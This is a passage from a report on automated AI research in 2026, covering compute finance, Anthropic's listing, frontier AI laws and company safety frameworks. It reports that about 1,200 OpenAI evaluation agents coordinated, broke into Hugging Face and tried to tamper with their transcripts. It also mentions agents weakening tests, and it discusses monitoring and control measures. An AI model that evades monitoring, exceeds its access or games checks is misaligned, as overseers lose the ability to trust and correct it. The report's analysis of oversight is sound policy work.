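|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 75% of revenue | 94% of revenue |
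| 2-fold | 120% | 240% |
| 4-fold | 240% | 960% |

A company that pays for its computers a year ahead can finance itself only if its revenue grows less than about 1.7-fold a year, even if it has no other costs. Frontier AI companies have grown much faster. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. They can rent computers instead of buying them, but then the computers' owner has to raise the money.

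### The loop through revenue

Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this economic loop as separate from the research loop, in which AI finds better algorithms. The economic loop can operate across a whole economy or inside one company, and they consider it obvious that it is already operating at the company level.

Suppose a 1% gain in a model's capability raises revenue by a%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by b%. If spending on both grows in step with revenue, the economic loop can accelerate progress without any help from better algorithms when

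a × b > 1

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, their product is 0.75, which is less than the 1 needed. But Cunningham and colleagues add this product to the strength of the research loop, and the total can exceed 1 even when neither part does.

The loop can fail at any of its three steps. Customers may not pay more for a better model if a rival sells one that is nearly as good. Extra revenue may buy little extra compute if chip prices rise. And a company may need all its new chips to serve customers, leaving none for research.

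Anthropic's accounts show some strain at the first two links. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fivefold. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth was slowing. Revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this partly on customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, some of the growth Anthropic lost went to OpenAI, so the loop weakened less for the industry than for Anthropic.

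Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. Without a further $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is a poor measure of the business. The premium for short-term compute matters more here because it reduced the amount of computing each dollar of revenue bought.

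### What the companies earn and spend

OpenAI's finances looked much weaker in 2025, the last full year with public figures. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies most of OpenAI's compute and owns a large stake in it. Such ties make the loop look stronger than it is, because some of the money a supplier invests returns to it as sales.

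Revenue has grown a great deal since then. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $100 billion a year, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

Four large cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the spending they have told investors to expect for all of 2026.

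| Company | Plan in late October | Change since July | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Low end up $5 billion | Up $10–20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Down $5 billion | Up by as much as $30 billion (January figure estimated) |
| Total | $720–740 billion | High end down $5 billion | Up about $80–100 billion |

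Much of this money goes to chip makers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter in November 2026.

The four companies' planned spending is about seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. The two figures don't have to match, because a data centre lasts for years and the cloud companies also use AI in their own products and rent it to others. But at present the economic loop is far from paying for itself. Profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services cover much of the gap, and lenders and shareholders the rest.

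### The autumn sell-off and Anthropic's listing

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) names three causes. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data centre companies to raise money. Investors doubted that the heavy spending on AI would earn an adequate return. And the Democrats had just won the midterm elections, raising fears that politicians would slow data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

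The first two causes are about capital. The third is a physical and political limit, but it also affects capital because lenders charge more for a project that may never get a permit.

The losses varied widely between companies. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) records falls of 17% for the chip designer AMD and 9% for Nvidia, but only 2.2% for Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent. Nebius and CoreWeave, two "neoclouds" that build data centres and rent out the chips, had lost at least half their value since early October.

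Some analysts wondered whether the sell-off would delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead two weeks later, on 19 November, and raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed just above $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

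Reports of Anthropic's value differ. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion at the close, while CBS News put the day's peak above $2 trillion. The share price fell only 16% from the peak to the close, so the two figures probably count different numbers of shares. Either way, investors who were selling shares in chip makers and neoclouds still invested a record sum in a frontier company.

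The cloud companies issued their latest spending plans before the sell-off, so those plans could not reflect it. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction also came before the sell-off, and Fitzgerald reports that it happened because other companies delivered capacity late. Bloomberg reported on the day of the fall that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius and two similar firms, which is a sign of caution but not a cut. The October plans do imply a pause in spending growth. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $205–225 billion for the last quarter, roughly what they spent in the third. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test of how they respond to the sell-off.

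### If investors lost confidence

A loss of investor confidence, which some people expect to halt the loop, looks unlikely to do so in the short run, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts its compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic could cover that part almost twice with its cash alone.

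Later payments are much larger. Anthropic owes $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, so its payments after September 2027 average about $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost a little under 60% of revenue. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, around three times its current rate. Tripling revenue would be modest for a company that has just grown twelvefold, but Anthropic would still owe the money if growth stopped. A PitchBook analyst estimated that if Anthropic spent over $600 billion before 2031 and revenue did not keep up, its value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, which would hurt investors but not ruin the company.

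The neoclouds are in a weaker position because they depend on borrowing. On 5 November, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. With the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, the implied chance of default is roughly

12.7% / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 21% a year

or about two in three over five years. The true chance is probably lower, since anyone who sells this insurance wants extra pay for the risk. But a company that faces such prices can't easily borrow for new buildings.

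If CoreWeave failed, its chips would still work for whoever bought them. A loss of confidence would reduce what companies build next, so it would take time to affect computing capacity. Even if chip sales fell by half, the world's AI computing capacity would still grow about 1.4-fold in a year. A frontier company with plenty of cash might get more compute, since weaker rivals would stop bidding. OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic because its own listing has reportedly slipped to 2027, and until then it has to rely on private investors, lenders and customers.

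So a slump in 2027 would probably slow the growth of compute and concentrate it in fewer companies. It would halt the loop only if it lasted for years, or if paying customers left as well.

### Whether automated research weakens the limit

If AI finds better algorithms, a company could keep improving its models on a fixed budget, because each dollar of compute would go further. This is the financial side of the argument for a software-driven explosion, and it is partly right. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which is worth far more than most companies could raise by cutting costs.

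But better software also makes chips more valuable, which raises their price. Todd observed in the spring of 2026 that the rental price of compute had usually fallen about 30% a year but had risen 30% in the past four months. He estimates that an H100 chip, which rents for around $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If such workers became good enough to replace office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for the chip.

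The next table combines a threefold gain in efficiency with different changes in price.

| Rental price of compute | Price after a year | What the same budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% in a year | 0.7 times | 4.3 times as much |
| Does not change | 1 times | 3 times as much |
| Rises 30% every four months | 2.2 times | 1.4 times as much |

The last row extrapolates a single four-month rise to a whole year, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Even so, the budget buys more than it did before. Automated research weakens the capital limit, but how much depends heavily on chip prices.

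Competition weakens the argument further. A company whose funding stopped growing would keep improving its AI, but its rivals would have much the same algorithms and more chips. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus centers on recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

### Selling the story and disclosing the facts

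A listed company has a motive to advertise that its research is accelerating, since faster research raises expected profits and supports the share price. Once listed, it must also publish quarterly accounts and tell investors about important risks, and they can sue if it misleads them.

Both pressures were visible in November. Rijo found a new warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This agrees with METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold already. The warning is weak independent evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this risk also attracts buyers.

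Shareholders have little formal power over how fast Anthropic develops AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust generally chooses most of the directors. The company must also balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But investors can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments, so it can't ignore those higher costs for long.

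### Signs that money has become the limit

Spending could slow because companies can't get enough chips or because they can't get enough money. The accounts would look different in each case.

| Figure to watch | If chips are the limit | If money is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price of short-term compute | High or rising | Falling, as landlords look for tenants |
| Stated reason for lower capital spending | Late deliveries | Borrowing costs or poor returns |
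| Cash compared with commitments due within a year | Ample | Barely enough, or too little |

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was short of chips. It had far more cash than it owed for the coming year, and it paid extra to get compute quickly. But CoreWeave was short of money. If Anthropic's short-term compute became cheap while its supplier commitments outgrew its cash and revenue, capital as well as chips would have begun to limit frontier research. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 doesn't show whether it is short of capital, because most of the loss reflects a rise in the value of its convertible debt as the company became more valuable.

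The most useful figure would be spending on research alone, which Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish every year. They also want a price index for research inputs, because compute usually gets cheaper while salaries do not, and no standard index fits that mixture. With both, an outsider could tell whether a company with a flat research budget was running fewer experiments or had only found cheaper ways to run them.

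## What the law requires of AI used to build AI

No law in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union or China limits how much of its research a frontier AI company may delegate to AI. All five regulate AI companies in other ways, and their laws differ mainly in whether a company's duties begin when it uses a model internally or only when it releases the model.

A law that applies to a model only once it is released does not cover the earlier period when the company is already using it to help build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents also involved unreleased models.

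### California, New York and Illinois

California's law came first, and the other two states copied most of it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

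One of these duties is to publish a report on each new model at release. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model in-house for months without publishing a report on it.

Other duties do cover in-house use. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews a model's risks before using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials with a specific need may see these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

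The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's control. Automated research isn't on this list, so a company has to discuss it only if its own assessment connects it to one of these outcomes. Even then, the company doesn't have to give a figure for how much research AI does.

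Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophe occurs. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit doesn't count.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of this definition. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity evaluations, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The tampering looks like deception meant to subvert monitoring, but lawyers could argue over whether the evaluation was designed to elicit it and whether the tampering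 materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident this serious is a borderline case, the rule probably misses many smaller failures that would be informative about automated research.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. The law itself, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same triggers as California's law and nearly the same provisions on internal use. It is stricter in some details. A company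 must report an incident within 72 hours, needs the office's agreement to send its risk summaries less often than quarterly, and can face a $3 million penalty for each violation after the first.

New York also requires large developers to register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. This duty applies well before release, but it is much less than a licence, since the registration form covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a model that a company uses only in its Californian offices and never releases may fall outside it.

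Illinois went further by requiring audits. SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, is the first American law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying or taking notes. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

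The auditor checks compliance with the law's duties, including those on internal use. The audit is useful when a company has made definite promises about automated research, but a vague framework is easy to comply with. The timing is also poor, because the framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028, a year after registration begins. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would be before the first compulsory audit.

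### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold and much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue continued for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

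The Act is weaker on internal use. Its duties apply to providers that put models on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Providers must consider risks from a model's development as well as its use, so the Act has some relevance to how a company makes the models it sells. But a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it keeps only for its own researchers.

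Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when identifying systemic risks, which is more direct than anything in the American laws, but it doesn't require companies to report how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues conclude that the reporting rules in California, New York and the EU either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies should report.

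Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, but the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, does not include AI research. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the Act is vague about how deep this understanding must be.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), EU disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California makes companies publish reports on the models they release. The two differ little for in-house models, because California also keeps summaries about those models confidential.

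China has no comprehensive AI law. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it publicly. Penalties for breaking the measures come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. China's national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

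| Law | Trigger | In force | Maximum penalty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Safety framework and quarterly risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same, plus registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same, plus registration and a yearly audit |
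| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risks from development count, but research before release is exempt |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Set by other laws | Not covered |

### When leading models fall below the trigger

The American duties on frontier models don't apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold that seemed a simple way to single out the most capable models. Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it, so they are exempt from those duties.

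All three states count later training, such as reinforcement learning, towards the total. That doesn't solve the problem, since Anthropic's figure reportedly includes later training too. Counting it would matter for a company that keeps improving one model instead of starting again. If the main run takes 6 × 10^25 operations and each later round adds 1 × 10^25, the model passes the threshold in the fifth round.

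The state laws don't mention the compute used to generate training data or to train a larger model that the new one learns from. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither approach counts the experiments that led to the training method, even though those experiments may have used far more compute than the final run.

Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. About a month later, a model of the same ability would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. To keep covering models of that ability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

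The revenue test can't fill this gap because the states apply it only to companies that have already met the compute test. Its only effect is to exempt small companies from duties.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under California's law, so it can't, for example, make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. But the safety framework, summaries of internal use and incident reports cover only frontier models. If most of a company's automated research runs on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the law encourages but doesn't require the company to report incidents with that model.

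California's whistleblower protection is broader, because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model, whatever its training compute. An employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a model that the reporting rules don't cover. But the protection applies only to staff responsible for assessing or managing safety incidents, so a researcher whose job is directing agents may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

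The threshold could still cover many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Kaplan's statement that outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute is a reason for caution about such forecasts. Even if they are right, the law could miss the model that is most useful for building its successor.

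Each state has a process for revising its definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass them. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is now difficult when coverage depends on training compute. New York's first report with recommendations is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

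A trigger based on revenue or research spending alone would be simple and would cover the largest companies regardless of what they trained, but it would miss a small company with much better algorithms. Chan and colleagues suggest stricter reporting for companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass some meaningful threshold of it. This criterion fits the purpose better than training compute, but somebody has to test for that ability, and a company may not know the result until the model is already in use. It is probably best to cover any company that meets at least one of these conditions, since each misses different cases.

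### The federal government's position

No US federal statute covers automated AI research, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency was using this power to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC sent the demands on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

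CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* places the subpoenas in the context of growing public concern about frontier models. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its shares to investors, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, so it may learn more about internal safeguards than California does from summaries that companies write. If a company advertised safeguards that its AI agents regularly evaded, the FTC might have a case for deception. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to automated research. An agent that quietly weakens the tests for the next model hasn't yet harmed any customer, and no consumer rule specifies how much research an agent may do. Investigations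 also begin only after something has gone wrong.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models and let companies choose whether to take part.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill the same month. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state AI laws for three years, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

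Senate negotiators later considered stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This draft too would override state laws.

The effect of either bill on automated research would depend on how it treats internal use. A power to block releases wouldn't stop a company from using the blocked model to develop the next one. Overriding state laws could also end the quarterly summaries of internal risk, since California's law doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Federal audits twice a year could be a good replacement if auditors examined in-house research, but if they examined only released products, the government would know less than it does now.

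### Proposals to go further

The mildest proposal is compulsory reporting. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard figures on AI's share of research contributions and on how fast algorithms improve. Companies would also report how they decide to expand a model's internal use, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, and incidents involving in-house systems. Outside evaluators might test a model before a company uses it internally. Governments could even place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

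The main objection to reporting is that a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals and to foreign governments, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, and California and New York already have channels for it. Reporting also seems to require little extra work, because leading companies already track many of these figures.

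Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody has established what value of such a metric indicates excessive risk. They propose instead that an auditor pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. This gives regulators a definite rule to enforce, but it would slow research, and people who understand every component of a system can still be wrong about how the whole will behave.

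Other proposals would limit the resources for automated research. A cap on compute is attractive because chips are easier to count than ideas. Bodkin and colleagues cite a plan by Lifland and others to cap compute for capabilities research and to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways for data centres to pause particular research workloads.

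A cap on research compute would slow research less if labour can easily replace compute. Under the formula Tadepalli used, halving research compute slows progress to about 73% of its former rate. A 1.8-fold increase in research labour would offset this, and AI could plausibly supply that. But if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal weights, even unlimited labour would only restore the original amount of research effort. A regulator who set a cap today wouldn't know which case applied.

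Companies could also be tempted to evade a cap by labeling as much work as possible as safety research, since the same experiment may improve both safety and capability. Regulators would need to inspect the workloads, which raises the problem of secrecy again. A cap in one country would also help rivals elsewhere, and Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind in some areas. This is a serious objection to a strict national cap, but a weaker one to an international cap that each side could verify.

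*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, proposes rules that tighten as AI becomes more autonomous. It argues that proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic focus too much on a model's abilities and too little on the loop in which AI improves AI.

| Level | What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No additional limits |
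| 2 | Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and activity logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited access to resources; compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, in principle; top-level security and joint international evaluation for any experiment |

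The essay also proposes barring any one system from controlling every step of the loop, requiring people to approve all major changes, and making companies carry liability insurance suited to their level. Separating the steps is probably its best idea, because it makes a flawed model less likely to both design its successor and judge that successor's safety.

Assigning a company to a level would be difficult because automation varies from task to task and can change faster than a licensing office works. Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A licence application that took six months could be out of date before anyone approved it. Regulators would also need scarce expertise, and Latham & Watkins already expect a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois.

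Licensing could also give a government too much power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let officials slow research at every company except a favoured one. Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones, so the rules might also concentrate the industry. These risks are good reasons to publish the licensing criteria and allow appeals, but weaker reasons to have no rules at all.

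The strictest proposal is to ban full autonomy. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Such a ban would restrict the leading companies little now, because people there still set priorities and approve major decisions. Later, a rival that ignored the ban might gain a large advantage over companies that followed it. The ban could also slow automated safety research.

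Defining the ban is even harder. A company could keep one employee to approve whatever the agents proposed, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom considered automated AI research a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could draw an effective line against it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A ban on unsupervised improvement would need a test for supervision that includes whether people understand the work.

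AI changes quickly, which is a problem for all these proposals. Even established regulators have trouble keeping up. Bodkin and colleagues note that US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI because it was evolving too quickly. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A law could, for example, require an outside review whenever a company's research passed a set rate of acceleration. Companies would first have to report that rate so that regulators knew when to act.

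### How a company's own rules become binding

The law currently makes automated research more visible, mostly to a few officials, but it can also limit that research indirectly. All three states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If the framework says the company will stop using a model for research when monitoring fails, that promise becomes legally binding, even though no legislature set the condition.

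For now, the only legal limits on automated research are those that companies write for themselves, and a company can change its own. California requires the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the company doesn't need the state's approval. The public would at least see that the company had removed a limit.

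## How companies and outside reviewers oversee automated research

In its safety framework, a company sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it looks for them and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include the ability to automate AI research among these dangerous abilities. Outside reviewers, chiefly METR, check some of the resulting judgements, using whatever access the companies allow.

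### How much automation is too much

Anthropic often revises its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version that year and was still the latest listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace within a single year. For the second to apply, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

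The doubling refers to the abilities of models, not the output of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because the earlier wording allowed either reading. The two readings differ widely, because Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly a tenfold rise in research labour productivity.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also had a lower level, for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach this level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and neither of the current routes mentions entry-level work. Anthropic dropped the level just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it, though there is a case for dropping a level that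 nobody can test properly.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other thresholds. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies may have revised their rules since.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or drives a doubling of the pace of progress | Closer monitoring of development, alignment assessments, security research |
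| OpenAI, April 2025, lower level | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, upper level | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, lower level | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates | Tighter security and a safety review, also for large internal deployments |
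| Google DeepMind, September 2025, upper level | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a competitive cost | Still tighter security and the same review |

A company working at twice its previous pace could exceed Anthropic's threshold, and arguably Google DeepMind's lower one, while remaining far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's upper level, the only level in the table that calls for a halt.

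Anthropic's main response to crossing its threshold is a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which examine a model's internal workings and try to provoke it into misbehaving. The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry because, in Anthropic's words as quoted by Zinner, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

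Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which estimate the danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust that chooses most of its directors must both approve the report if the decision depends partly on how little Anthropic adds to the danger from other companies. The paper also says an independent review is compulsory only if both the model is "highly capable", a very high threshold, and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. Since April the trust has been able to ask for an outside review at any time. It did not ask for one of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should at least do so next time.

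### The right conclusion with the wrong evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of the weakness came from a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

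METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it probably would have disagreed based on the report alone. By then, METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. This is decent evidence about a model people have been using for months, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to give a new model to its own researchers.

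Pre-release tests are also becoming less decisive. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success, and METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

When METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The review was useful because someone outside the company asked the questions, but METR depended heavily on the company it was reviewing.

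### A factor just under two

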